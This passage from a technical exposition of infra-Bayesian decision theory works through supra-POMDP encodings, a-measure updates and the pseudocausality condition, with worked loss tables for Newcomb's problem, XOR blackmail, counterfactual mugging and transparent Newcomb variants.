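- **The episode continues and a ≠ π(h).** The agent has contradicted the prediction. The transition returns only the zero contribution, so all the probability on this path vanishes.
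- **The episode is over.** The transition returns Θ₀, whatever the action, and the adversary can choose a new prediction for the next episode.

The adversary can base each choice on everything that has happened so far. Each of its strategies, combined with the agent's policy, gives a contribution over complete histories. The agent's worst-case loss is the largest expected loss under any of these contributions.

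The construction needs a hard-coded policy for every policy the agent could follow, and the number of policies grows quickly. An agent that sees one of ten possible signals and then chooses between two actions has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies.

### The opaque Newcomb's problem

In the opaque problem, the agent acts before it observes anything, so an episode begins in one of two states, one for each hard-coded policy. If the policy is to one-box, one-boxing leads to $1 million and two-boxing makes all the probability vanish. If the policy is to two-box, two-boxing leads to $1,000 and one-boxing makes all the probability vanish. The loss is 0 for $1 million and 1 for $1,000.

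| | Hard-coded policy: one-box | Hard-coded policy: two-box | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | 0 | 0 (all probability vanishes) | 0 |
| Agent two-boxes | 0 (all probability vanishes) | 1 | 1 |

One-boxing has a worst-case loss of 0, which is also the optimal loss L* of the original problem. This holds for any number of episodes. An agent with this supra-POMDP among its hypotheses must therefore converge to one-boxing to have low regret on that hypothesis.

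When the agent one-boxes, a false prediction is as good for the adversary as a correct one, since both give a loss of 0. This is acceptable because the encoding only has to ensure that false predictions don't raise the worst-case loss of the best policy or make another policy look better than it is.

### XOR blackmail

In XOR blackmail, the agent can act against the prediction only if it receives a letter, so even when the prediction is false, some probability can remain on outcomes where the agent never contradicts it. As before, termites come with probability 0.01, and the loss is 0.001 for paying and 1 for termite damage. If the hard-coded policy is to pay, a letter comes only when there are no termites, and if it is to refuse, a letter comes only when there are termites.

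Suppose the agent's policy is to pay. If the adversary predicts this correctly, the expected loss is

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099.

If the adversary hard-codes refusal as the prediction instead, there is a 0.99 chance that no letter arrives and the agent loses nothing. There is a 0.01 chance that a letter arrives and the agent pays, but this contradicts the prediction, so that 0.01 is removed. This leaves a contribution with a total probability of 0.99 and an expected loss of 0. The adversary therefore prefers the correct prediction, and the worst-case loss of paying is 0.01099.

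Now suppose the agent's policy is to refuse. A correct prediction gives

0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01.

If the adversary hard-codes payment, a letter arrives with probability 0.99. The agent refuses to pay, which contradicts the prediction, so this case adds nothing to the expected loss. With probability 0.01, there are termites but no letter. The agent then has no chance to contradict the prediction, so this case counts, with a loss of 1. The expected loss is again 0.01.

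| | Hard-coded policy: pay | Hard-coded policy: refuse | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays | 0.01099 (nothing vanishes) | 0 (0.01 vanishes) | 0.01099 |
| Agent refuses | 0.01 (0.99 vanishes) | 0.01 (nothing vanishes) | 0.01 |

Refusing is better by 0.00099, which corresponds to $990 per episode, the average cost of paying the blackmailer. Each policy's worst-case loss equals its loss when the blackmailer predicts it correctly. The result again holds for any number of episodes.

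The top right cell of the table also gives an example of partial membership. For an agent that pays, "no letter and no termites, with certainty" belongs to the supracontribution to degree 0.99.

The vanishing probability changes the agent's choice in Newcomb's problem, and also in counterfactual mugging, where removing contradictions changes the answer from refusing to paying. It isn't needed in XOR blackmail, because the chance of termites doesn't depend on the prediction. Refusing would be better in the worst case by the same $990 even if the agent could contradict a prediction and still receive the ordinary payoffs.

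### Whether the encoding assumes its answer

On the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy said that infra-Bayesianism "basically solves all the paradoxes, like Newcomb's problem". A reader challenged this kind of claim in the comments on a critical review of the theory, arguing that Nirvana, the infinite reward that the modeller assigns by hand to cases where the prediction is false, is an artificial addition. The worst-case rule ignores those cases because their reward is infinite, so the reader thought it would be simpler to cross them out at the start. On this view, infra-Bayesianism returns the answer that the modeller put in, and the extra step only makes that answer look as though it came from the theory. The reader would have been more impressed if the infinite reward had followed from the theory.

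Other discussions of the theory lend this some support. Another reader asked Kosoy whether an agent that assumes the best case would behave the same way in Newcomb's problem if false predictions gave infinitely negative reward, and she said it would. So pessimism itself isn't what makes the agent one-box. Kosoy uses the worst case because it guarantees the agent a certain level of performance in any environment that fits the hypothesis, which best-case reasoning can't do. A third reader pointed out that, in Newcomb's problem, the infra-Bayesian agent chooses just as a follower of evidential decision theory would if it assigned zero probability to Omega being wrong. The writer who had presented the example agreed, but added that the two agents choose differently in counterfactual mugging.

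The Newcomb experiment by Aryal and colleagues doesn't answer the objection either, because any agent that compared whole policies using the rules they supplied would make the same choice.

In the technical part of her reply to the original challenge, Kosoy said that Nirvana is unnecessary, because the transition can vanish when the agent contradicts the prediction. Appel has written that what began as a "weird hack that happens to work" now follows naturally from the most elegant form of the mathematics. This has some basis, since the theory's update rule already uses measures with a total below 1. But the modeller still has to specify that probability vanishes when the agent contradicts the prediction, which is very close to crossing out the false cases, as the reader suggested.

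The encoding differs slightly from crossing out every false prediction completely. That would leave each policy with only the loss it gets when Omega predicts it correctly, so the best policy would always win. The supra-POMDP removes only the probability of the histories in which the agent contradicts the prediction. The adversary can still use the rest, which is enough to make the agent miss the best payoff in the full-box version of transparent Newcomb. The reader saw that failure as further evidence for the objection, but it also means that the encoding doesn't always give the answer the modeller had in mind.

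The rest of Kosoy's reply was about learning, which she considered more important. She thought causal and evidential decision theory were too simple to be the main standard of comparison because they assume that the agent already knows how the world works. She instead compared classical reinforcement learners, which fail in some repeated Newcomb-like games, with an infra-Bayesian learner, which provably reaches the best payoff under pseudocausality. She added that the infra-Bayesian learner is a standard for algorithms to meet, not yet a concrete algorithm. The reader accepted that the focus on learning was an insight but still expected a good learner to solve the problems that pseudocausality excludes.

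This part of the reply is more persuasive. The objection seems correct for a single game with known rules. In the supra-POMDP for Newcomb's problem, Omega's predictions are never wrong, and one-boxing follows from that. But a learner doesn't have to assume that this hypothesis is true. Its prior can also include a hypothesis in which a coin toss decides whether the box is filled, and it can use its record to find out which hypothesis fits. As with any Bayesian learner, the modeller has to supply the possible rules but doesn't have to say which are true.

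Kosoy's reply doesn't settle whether predictors require sets of environments. A Bayesian learner could instead use hypotheses that take the agent's policy as an input, then choose the policy with the lowest expected loss. A reader of another introduction to the theory asked why one wouldn't combine Bayesianism with updateless decision theory in this way. The main answer was that a Bayesian learner needs realizability, whereas an infra-Bayesian learner doesn't, because its hypotheses can leave parts of the world unspecified. Gelb's examples don't use that advantage, because each supra-POMDP specifies the predictor's rule exactly and leaves only the prediction unspecified.

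## How the agent updates and still follows its plan

In counterfactual mugging, the agent has to decide whether to pay after it has seen the coin land heads. If it fixes its whole policy before the toss, it only has to compare the policies' worst-case losses. If it chooses each action when the time comes, it also needs a rule for revising its hypothesis after an observation. Under the revised hypothesis, the best action should be the one that the best policy already prescribed, a property called dynamic consistency. A Bayesian agent is dynamically consistent as long as the environment responds only to its actions. An agent that applies Bayes' rule separately to each environment in a set can lose this consistency, even without a predictor.

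### Why separate conditioning fails

Kosoy and Appel show this with a guessing game. The agent sees how a fair coin has landed and then says "heads" or "tails". It is in one of two environments and assigns them no probabilities. In the first, Copy, it earns a reward of 1 if it names the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, Reverse Heads, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says, but after heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The worst environment is the one with the lowest expected reward.

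Saying "tails" after tails helps in Copy and costs nothing in Reverse Heads. That leaves two policies to compare.

| Policy | Copy | Reverse Heads | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the side that came up | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The better plan is to say "tails" however the coin lands. Suppose it lands heads. Heads had probability one half in both environments, so Bayes' rule keeps both in the set and makes heads certain in each. Saying "heads" would then earn 1 in Copy and 0 in Reverse Heads, while saying "tails" would earn 0 in Copy and 1 in Reverse Heads. The worst case is 0 either way, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

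An agent that conditions separately abandons the plan if the payoffs change slightly. Suppose saying "heads" after heads earns 0.1 in Reverse Heads instead of 0. Always saying "tails" is still the better plan, with a worst case of 0.5 compared with 0.3 for naming the side that came up. But after heads, separate conditioning leaves "heads" guaranteeing 0.1 and "tails" guaranteeing 0, so the agent says "heads".

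The conditioned environments leave out what the agent would have earned had the coin landed tails. The expected amount was 0.5 in Copy but only 0.25 in Reverse Heads, and this difference was part of the reason for the plan.

Separate conditioning also discards how strongly each environment predicted the observation. If one environment gave it a probability of 0.5 and another 0.01, both count equally afterwards. The calculation can preserve this difference by leaving the probabilities at their original size, but it must then also keep the rewards from histories that didn't happen, which held the other 99% of the second environment's probability. Without those rewards, the second environment could contribute a reward of at most 0.01, and the minimum would usually fall on the environment that the evidence counts against.

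### A-measures

Kosoy and Appel therefore attach a constant to each measure. An a-measure (short for affine measure) is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ ≥ 0 is a scale factor and b ≥ 0 is a constant. If f gives the reward for each history, the value of the a-measure is

λ E_μ[f] + b.

The scaled distribution λμ covers the histories that are still possible, and b holds the expected reward from those already excluded. Before any observation, an ordinary environment combined with a policy gives λ = 1 and b = 0. A hypothesis becomes a set of a-measures, and its value is the lowest value of any member. (The full theory also admits measures with negative parts, provided b is large enough to offset them, but these matter only in intermediate steps.)

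Contributions, the measures with missing probability used to encode predictors, can also be written as a-measures. If reward is 1 minus loss, missing probability has a loss of 0 and so a reward of 1. A contribution θ with total probability t then corresponds to the a-measure (θ, 1 − t).

### The update step by step

Suppose the agent observes h. Let g be the reward for each history that h excludes, and write m for λμ. The update has three steps.

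1. In each a-measure, keep the part of m on histories that begin with h, without rescaling it.
2. Multiply the measure of each excluded history by its reward g, and add the total to b.
3. Renormalize the whole set by subtracting one number, V₀, from every constant and then dividing every measure and every constant by another number, P.

The first two steps turn (m, b) into

(m restricted to h, b + Σ m(x) g(x)), where the sum runs over the excluded histories x.

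V₀ is the worst-case value the agent would have at the start if every history through h had reward 0 and the excluded histories still had reward g. V₁ is the same quantity if every history through h had reward 1. If the hypothesis depends on the agent's policy, V₀ uses the worst continuation after h and V₁ uses the best. The difference P = V₁ − V₀ measures how much the worst-case value at the start depends on the reward after h. The third step applies the same operation to every a-measure, so it doesn't affect the agent's choice.

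In the guessing game, each environment keeps a measure of 0.5 on heads. The constant is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in Copy and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in Reverse Heads.

| After heads, the agent says | Copy | Reverse Heads | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

These are the values from before the toss, and "tails" is again the better answer. Here V₀ is 0.25, V₁ is 0.75 and P is 0.5, so after renormalization the two worst cases are 0 and 0.5.

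When a hypothesis contains a single probability distribution, P is the ordinary probability of h and the update reduces to Bayes' rule. Aryal and colleagues used this to check their program. They gave an infra-Bayesian agent one a-measure containing the same prior as a Bayesian agent, and ran both on four two-lever games with the same random seeds. The two agents' choices and cumulative regret were identical. Because the first two steps are linear, they create no new corners in a set of a-measures, so the program stores and updates only the corners the agent started with.

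The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published the update rule in 1993, before infra-Bayesianism existed. They described beliefs as preferences between actions and didn't use a-measures.

### The consistency result

Let σ be the agent's policy everywhere except after h, and let τ be its policy after h. Write V(σ, τ) for the worst-case value of the combined policy at the start, and V_h(τ) for the value of τ under the updated hypothesis. Kosoy and Appel proved that

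V(σ, τ) = V₀ + P × V_h(τ).

V₀ and P depend on σ but not on τ, so as long as P is positive, the agent ranks continuations after h the same way it did at the start, including ties. In the guessing game, "tails" gives 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 and "heads" gives 0.25 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25, which match the first table. Kosoy and Appel proved that updating on two observations one after the other gives the same result as updating once on both. If P is 0, the update is undefined, but then no reward after h could improve the worst case.

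A Bayesian agent doesn't need g because it uses a single distribution. The excluded histories add the same amount to the value of every continuation, and renormalization subtracts it. When an agent uses a set of environments, the amount differs between environments and can change which one is worst.

This is why the update depends on the agent's reward function. If the agent in the guessing game did not care about rewards after tails, both constants would be 0 and it would be indifferent after heads, as with separate conditioning.

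The update also depends on what the agent would have done on the excluded branch. Suppose the agent would have made the mistake of saying "heads" after tails. The constant for Copy then falls to 0, while the constant for Reverse Heads stays at 0.25. After heads, saying "heads" now guarantees 0.25 and saying "tails" guarantees 0. The better answer has switched from "tails" to "heads", although nothing on the heads branch has changed.

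The agent must know its whole policy, including what it would have done in situations that never arose. Kosoy and Appel present this demanding requirement as part of a theoretical standard and accept that real agents don't meet it. One reader doubted that agents with limited computing power should aim for full consistency, since people manage without it. Kosoy saw no reason to weaken a requirement that the theory already satisfies, though she expected practical algorithms might use simplified updates.

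Another reader asked why an agent that has seen heads should defer to its earlier self, and thought "heads" was the better answer in the version that pays 0.1. Kosoy replied that the same question applies to Bayes' rule, since nothing forces an agent's present beliefs to follow from its old ones. But regret is defined relative to the prior, she argued, so an algorithm designed for low regret should stay consistent with that prior. She made an exception for cases where the earlier self has reason to trust the later self's reasoning more than its own. Her defence works for an agent that aims for low regret over the whole course of play, but it doesn't show why an agent that only wants the best guarantee from the present moment on should keep the constant.

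### Counterfactual mugging before and after the toss

Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the coin lands heads, an agent that conditions in the ordinary way compares −$100 with $0 and refuses. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps a measure of 0.5 on heads and adds the expected payoff from tails as a constant. The constant is 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000 if Omega predicted payment and $0 if Omega predicted refusal. If Omega predicted correctly, paying is still worth 0.5 × (−$100) + $5,000 = $4,950 and refusing is still worth $0, so the agent pays.

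The agent's action can influence the $5,000, even though Omega has already made its prediction and the constant is fixed within each environment. This is because the hypothesis contains one environment for each prediction, and the agent's action determines which of them is worst.

Gelb's normalized losses are 0 for receiving $10,000, 0.990 for receiving nothing and 1 for paying $100. The calculation with these losses includes the false predictions. Each constant is now the expected loss from tails, which is 0 if the hard-coded policy is to pay and 0.5 × 0.990 = 0.495 if it is to refuse. When the agent contradicts the hard-coded policy, the measure on heads becomes zero but the constant remains.

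| After heads | Hard-coded policy: pay | Hard-coded policy: refuse | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays | 0.5 × 1 + 0 = 0.5 | 0 + 0.495 = 0.495 | 0.5 |
| Agent refuses | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0.5 × 0.990 + 0.495 = 0.990 | 0.990 |

The worst-case losses are the same as before the toss, 0.5 for paying and 0.990 for refusing. Without the constants, the worst-case loss would still be 0.5 for paying but only 0.495 for refusing, so the agent would refuse and keep its $100.

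In a related problem, Parfit's hitchhiker, the constant makes no difference and the scale factor determines the agent's choice. A driver finds the agent stranded in a desert and takes it to the city only if he predicts that it will pay him on arrival. His predictions are right 99% of the time. The reward is 0 for dying in the desert, 0.4 for surviving and paying, and 0.5 for surviving without paying. Suppose the hypothesis gives the chance of each outcome separately for each policy, without hard-coded predictions. Reaching the city rules out death, which has reward 0, so the constant is 0 under either policy. The remaining measure is 0.99 if the agent's policy is to pay and 0.01 if it isn't. Paying is therefore worth 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396, and not paying is worth 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. An agent that rescaled both measures to 1 would compare 0.4 with 0.5 and not pay.

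### Updateless choice and learning from evidence

An infra-Bayesian agent is updateless in the sense that no observation makes it prefer a different policy from the one it judged best at the start. Kosoy and Appel proved that a set of environments that respond to the agent's policy has a corresponding infra-Bayesian hypothesis if changes to the policy in the very distant future have little effect on what happens now. This condition excludes, for example, an Omega that fills the box only if the agent will one-box in every future round, but allows one that looks 100 rounds ahead. The best policies under the hypothesis are the ones with the highest worst-case expected reward before any observation. If the set has only one member, these are the policies that updateless decision theory recommends. The theorem allows hypotheses that specify outcomes separately for each policy, as in the hitchhiker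 example. An encoding with hard-coded predictions can't always reproduce such hypotheses.

The agent still learns, because it can hold several hypotheses and shift weight between them. If hypothesis i has prior weight wᵢ, its weight after h is

wᵢPᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼPⱼ,

where Pᵢ is the value of P under hypothesis i. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with Pᵢ in place of the probability of the observation. A hypothesis under which h could not have happened has Pᵢ = 0 and drops out. So does one under which even the maximum reward after h wouldn't improve the worst case, as can happen with a hypothesis that allows anything at all. The weights therefore reflect how much is at stake under each hypothesis as well as how well it predicted the evidence.

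An updateless agent of this kind won't pay everyone who claims to be Omega. Suppose it gives weight w to the counterfactual-mugging hypothesis and 1 − w to the hypothesis that a stranger is tossing the coin and never pays out on tails. In a single episode, paying is worth $4,950w − $50(1 − w) and refusing is worth nothing, so the agent pays only if w is above 1%. Because the agent is dynamically consistent, it applies the same threshold to its prior weight after seeing heads. If the game is repeated and the agent once receives $10,000 on tails, it rules out the stranger hypothesis.

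An agent that follows a policy chosen at the start can still learn, because the policy can prescribe different actions after different records. Kosoy and Appel proved that if a class of hypotheses is learnable, an agent can learn it by choosing, for each discount factor, the best policy under a prior that gives every hypothesis in the class some weight.

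## The pseudocausality condition and how to test for it

In the supra-POMDP, the adversary can still use a harmful false prediction if the agent never gets a chance to act against it. This can make the best policy look worse than it is. The pseudocausality condition excludes such cases. Kosoy and Appel stated it in 2020 as a property of hypotheses, and Gelb restated it in 2025 as a property of a Newcombian problem and its losses. The two versions disagree on one of the six standard problems, the empty-box version of transparent Newcomb.

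### Causal, pseudocausal and acausal hypotheses

The 2020 version applies to a belief function, which assigns to each policy π a set H(π) of probability distributions over complete histories. These are the distributions that the hypothesis allows if the agent follows π. (Strictly, the members are a-measures, but all those below have scale factor 1 and constant 0.) If the hypothesis specifies the rules completely and the predictor is always right, H(π) contains only the distribution that results when Omega correctly predicts π.

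A hypothesis is causal if all its distributions come from environments that respond only to actions. More exactly, for each distribution in H(π), a single environment must produce that distribution under π and some member of H(π′) under every other policy π′. Newcomb's problem with an opaque box is causal, since it is equivalent to an ordinary environment in which one-boxing leads to a full box.

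XOR blackmail isn't causal. The letter arrives with probability 0.99 if the owner's policy is to pay and 0.01 if it is to refuse, and it arrives before the owner acts. An environment that responds only to actions would have to send the letter with the same probability under both policies.

At the other extreme, an acausal hypothesis can depend on the policy in any way, apart from technical conditions such as the limit on how much influence choices in the very distant future can have.

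Pseudocausality lies in between. Let C(π) be the set of histories compatible with π, meaning that every action in the history is the one π would take after the observations up to that point. Let supp(μ) be the set of histories to which the distribution μ gives positive probability. A hypothesis is pseudocausal if, for any two policies π and π′,

if μ is in H(π) and supp(μ) ⊆ C(π′), then μ is in H(π′).

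When the "if" part holds, the two policies can differ only in situations that have probability 0 under μ. So under the condition, whether μ is possible cannot depend on what a policy would do in those situations.

Every causal hypothesis without Nirvana is pseudocausal. If π′ takes the same actions as π along every history that occurs under μ, then the environment that produces μ when the agent follows π also produces μ when the agent follows π′. But a pseudocausal hypothesis need not be causal. In XOR blackmail, the owner sometimes gets a letter whether their policy is to pay or to refuse, and their response shows which policy they follow. Neither policy's distribution is compatible with the other policy, so the condition holds trivially. Counterfactual mugging also satisfies it trivially, because the coin lands heads half the time and the agent's response then reveals its policy.

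Kosoy and Appel proved that any pseudocausal hypothesis can be turned into a causal one by adding Nirvana, which gives infinite reward. For each distribution the hypothesis allows, the construction sends the agent to Nirvana whenever its action departs from the policy that the distribution belongs to. Removing every distribution that includes Nirvana recovers the original hypothesis. So a pseudocausal hypothesis behaves like a set of ordinary environments in which contradicting a prediction leads to Nirvana. Acausal hypotheses in general have no such representation.

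### What the world has to keep track of

In 2021, Appel reworked these definitions and characterised each type of hypothesis by what a state of the world has to contain.

| Type | State of the world | How the agent's choice has an effect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | an environment with a response to every possible action | the environment responds to the action | opaque Newcomb |
| Pseudocausal | a complete history of actions and observations, fixed in advance | an action that departs from the history produces a contradiction | XOR blackmail, counterfactual mugging |
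| Acausal | a policy and a complete history compatible with it | the policy itself determines which states are possible | full-box transparent Newcomb |

Each example belongs to the narrowest type that includes it. Appel calls the fixed history in the pseudocausal case a destiny. If the agent's next action matches the destiny, the destiny's next observation occurs and the process continues. If the action doesn't match, the contradiction counts as the maximum reward. The adversary therefore avoids destinies that the agent is likely to contradict, so an agent can protect itself against a bad destiny with a policy that contradicts it.

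Appel explained that pseudocausal hypotheses still allow the policy some non-causal influence on the environment, because "reality will adjust itself so contradictions don't happen". What the agent does after heads can be correlated with what happens after tails, even though neither causes the other. Appel was correcting a reader's summary of this work, which said that pseudocausal hypotheses exclude any influence of the policy on the environment.

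Appel also proved that any sufficiently well-behaved supra-POMDP gives rise to a pseudocausal hypothesis, possibly after rescaling. If no transition loses probability, the hypothesis is causal. An acausal hypothesis requires the extra step of restricting the starting state to states that contain the agent's actual policy.

Gelb's encoding doesn't include that extra step, so it turns every Newcombian problem into a pseudocausal hypothesis, even when the problem isn't pseudocausal. In those cases, the hypothesis describes an altered version of the problem in which Omega can make mistakes, as long as the agent has no opportunity to expose them.

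### Gelb's condition as a procedure

Whether the substitution matters depends on the losses, and Gelb's version of pseudocausality takes them into account. Let ν^π be the distribution over outcomes of one episode when Omega correctly predicts π. A Newcombian problem is pseudocausal in her sense if it has an optimal policy π* such that, for every policy π,

if supp(ν^π) ⊆ C(π*), then π is also optimal.

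Suppose the agent follows π* but the adversary hard-codes π. If every possible outcome of π is compatible with π*, the agent never contradicts the prediction, no probability vanishes, and the agent gets the loss that π would have had. Gelb's condition requires that loss to be L*, so that the false prediction does no harm.

One can check the condition for a small problem in four steps.

1. List all the policies.
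2. For each policy, write down every outcome that has positive probability when Omega predicts the policy correctly, and calculate the expected loss. The lowest expected loss is L*.
3. Choose an optimal policy and compare it with each policy that is not optimal. Look for a possible outcome of the worse policy that includes an action the optimal policy would not have taken after the same observations.
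4. If every worse policy has such an outcome, the problem passes. Otherwise, repeat the third step with another optimal policy. The problem fails if none of the optimal policies works.

Compatibility depends only on the agent's actions, so an outcome can be compatible with a policy even if it never happens when Omega predicts that policy correctly. For example, "the box is empty and the agent one-boxes" is compatible with always one-boxing, although an agent with that policy never sees an empty box under the full-box rule.

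The table shows the results for all six problems. Policies in the transparent problems again list the empty-box action first, with 1 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing.

| Problem | Optimal policies | How the worse policies differ from an optimal one | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | one-box | a two-boxer takes both boxes | passes |
| XOR blackmail | refuse | a payer usually gets a letter, and then pays | passes |
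| Counterfactual mugging | pay | a refuser sees heads half the time, and then refuses | passes |
| Transparent, empty-box | (1,2) | (1,1) one-boxes on a full box; (2,1) and (2,2) two-box on an empty one | passes |
| Transparent, full-box | (1,1) and (2,1) | no outcome of (1,2) conflicts with (1,1), and none of (2,2) conflicts with (2,1) | fails |
| Transparent, noisy full-box | (1,1) and (2,1) | (1,2) and (2,2) sometimes see a full box, and then two-box | passes |

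### The full-box version with a perfect predictor

Only the full-box version fails the pseudocausality condition. Omega fills Box B if and only if it expects the agent to one-box when it sees the box full, so correct predictions lead to these outcomes.

| Policy | Box B | Agent's action | Payoff | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | full | one-boxes | $1,000,000 | 0 |
| (1,2) | empty | one-boxes | $0 | 1 |
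| (2,1) | full | one-boxes | $1,000,000 | 0 |
| (2,2) | empty | two-boxes | $1,000 | 0.999 |

The optimal loss is 0, and both (1,1) and (2,1) achieve it. The policy (1,1) fails the test because of (1,2), which isn't optimal. The only outcome of (1,2) is that the agent sees an empty box and takes it alone. An agent following (1,1) would do the same on seeing an empty box, so that outcome is compatible with (1,1). The policy (2,1) fails because of (2,2), whose only outcome is that the agent sees an empty box and takes both boxes. An agent following (2,1) would do that too. Since both optimal policies fail the test, the problem isn't pseudocausal.

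Pairing each policy with each hard-coded prediction shows the effect on the encoding. A dash marks a contradiction, which counts as a loss of 0.

| Agent's policy | Prediction (1,1) | Prediction (1,2) | Prediction (2,1) | Prediction (2,2) | Worst-case loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | – | 1 | 0 |
| (1,2) | – | 1 | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| (2,1) | 0 | – | 0 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0 |
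| (2,2) | – | – | – | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

Suppose the agent's policy is (2,1) and the adversary hard-codes (2,2). The prediction is wrong about what the agent would do with a full box. But because of that prediction, Omega leaves the box empty, so the agent takes both boxes, as predicted, and gets $1,000. The agent could prove the prediction wrong only by one-boxing on a full box, which it never sees.

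An agent with this hypothesis finds (2,1) and (2,2) equally good. It knows to take both boxes if Box B is empty, but it has no reason to prefer either action if the box is full. Comparing the other columns doesn't break the tie, because the two policies have the same loss under every prediction. Some of the zeros for (2,1) represent winning $1 million and the corresponding zeros for (2,2) represent contradictions, but the encoding doesn't distinguish between them.

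If the agent happened to choose (2,1) and a real Omega predicted it correctly, the agent would win the million. But the theory guarantees only a loss of at most 0.999, and an agent that always loses 0.999 has no regret relative to the encoded problem, even though its regret in the original problem is 0.999.

Repetition makes no difference here, because the adversary can hard-code (2,2) at the start of every episode and the agent never contradicts it. Infinite reward for a contradiction doesn't help either, because the probability of a contradiction is exactly 0. The noisy version passes because Omega fills the box by mistake with some probability, and even a small one means the agent will sometimes see a full box.

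Kosoy and Appel gave a rule of thumb for when a perfect predictor causes this difficulty. It arises when the agent has to give something up in a good situation to make that situation possible, but not when the agent has to make a bad situation worse to prevent it. In the full-box problem, the agent has to leave $1,000 behind on seeing a full box. If Omega falsely predicts that the agent would take the money, the agent never sees the full box and so can't show that the prediction was wrong. In XOR blackmail, an owner who gets a letter may be tempted to pay, but a policy of refusing makes such letters rare. If Omega falsely predicts that the agent would give in, the bad situation arises and the agent can show that the prediction was wrong by refusing.

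Gelb's condition requires only one optimal policy to pass, and changing the problem slightly shows why this is enough. Suppose Box A held $1 million instead of $1,000, and the agent cared only about getting at least $1 million. Then (2,2) would also be optimal, since taking both boxes when Box B is empty would pay $1 million. The policy (1,1) would still fail, because Omega could falsely predict (1,2) and leave Box B empty, so the agent would get nothing. But (2,1) would pass. The only worse policy would be (1,2), which one-boxes when Box B is empty, and an agent following (2,1) would contradict that prediction as soon as it took both boxes. An infra-Bayesian agent needs only one policy with a worst-case loss of L*, so it could choose (2,1) even though (1,1) fails.

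### The empty-box version

Under the empty-box rule, agents following (1,1) or (1,2) see a full box, because they would one-box on an empty one. Agents following (1,1) take only the full box and get $1 million, while those following (1,2) take both boxes and get $1,001,000. Agents following (2,1) or (2,2) see an empty box, take both and get $1,000.

The best policy is therefore (1,2). Under this policy, the agent plans to take only Box B when it sees that the box is empty, which would leave the agent with nothing. But because the agent would do this, Omega never leaves the box empty, so the agent never has to carry out the plan. Here are the losses in the encoding, with dashes again marking contradictions.

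| Agent's policy | Prediction (1,1) | Prediction (1,2) | Prediction (2,1) | Prediction (2,2) | Worst-case loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0.001 | – | – | – | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| (1,2) | – | 0 | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| (2,1) | 0.001 | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (2,2) | – | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every policy's worst-case loss equals its true loss, so the agent chooses (1,2). Suppose the adversary tries to hurt this agent by predicting that it would two-box on an empty box. Omega then leaves the box empty, which puts the agent in the situation the prediction was about. The agent one-boxes, and the probability vanishes. In the full-box version, the corresponding false prediction keeps the agent out of the situation where it could respond.

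Under the empty-box rule, the agent can't expose some false predictions. If the agent follows (2,1) and the adversary hard-codes (1,1), Omega fills the box, and the agent takes only that box, as predicted. Omega was wrong about what the agent would do with an empty box. But this error gives the agent $1 million instead of $1,000, so the adversary has no reason to cause it.

### Where the two definitions disagree

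This harmless error is enough to make the empty-box problem fail the 2020 condition. If the hypothesis contains only the correct outcome for each policy, H((1,1)) contains only the distribution in which the agent certainly sees a full box and one-boxes. An agent following (2,1) would also one-box on seeing a full box, so the condition requires H((2,1)) to contain that distribution too. But H((2,1)) contains only the distribution in which the agent certainly sees an empty box and takes both boxes.

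The second violation is that the outcome of (1,2), in which the agent sees a full box and takes both boxes, is compatible with (2,2) but never occurs under it. The extra members that the 2020 theory adds to each set repair neither violation. They leave worst-case values unchanged, and the only ordinary probability distribution with a constant of 0 in each set is still the original one.

The two conditions agree on the other five problems. In general, if a problem has one outcome distribution per policy and passes the 2020 condition, it also passes Gelb's. To see why, let π* be an optimal policy for such a problem, and let π be a policy whose outcomes are all compatible with π*. The 2020 condition requires ν^π to be in H(π*), whose only member is the distribution for π*. The two distributions are therefore identical, so π has the same loss as π* and is optimal too.

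The empty-box problem shows that the reverse doesn't hold. The 2020 condition excludes any outcome that depends on what the agent would do in a situation of probability 0, whether the dependence helps or harms the agent. Gelb's condition excludes this dependence only where it would make an optimal policy look worse than it is. Kosoy and Appel's rule of thumb matches Gelb's verdict better than their formal definition does, because an empty box is a bad situation that one-boxing makes worse but a policy of one-boxing prevents.

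Because Gelb's condition depends on the losses, the same rule can pass with some payoffs and fail with others. Suppose a full Box B contains a bill for $1 million that the agent must pay if it takes the box, and Omega still follows the empty-box rule. The best policies are then (2,1) and (2,2), which lead to an empty box and a gain of $1,000. If Omega falsely predicted (1,1), an agent following (2,1) would find Box B full, take it alone as predicted, and have to pay the bill. If Omega falsely predicted (1,2), an agent following (2,2) would find Box B full, take both boxes as predicted, and have to pay the bill, though it would also collect the $1,000 from Box A. Both optimal policies fail, so the problem isn't pseudocausal in Gelb's sense.

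This happens even though two-boxing on an empty box pays $1,000 more than one-boxing and avoids the bill. A causal decision theory agent would do well, while the infra-Bayesian agent would find no policy that guarantees better than a $999,000 loss. So the condition doesn't simply sort problems by how hard they are for other decision theories.

The 2020 condition doesn't involve losses, so whether a set of rules satisfies it doesn't depend on what the agent wants. One argument for such a condition is that an agent is never completely certain which problem it is in. If it sees something that should have had probability 0, it should conclude that it is in a different problem, and what it does next is part of its policy for that other problem. It would then be natural for the outcome of the first problem not to depend on that choice.

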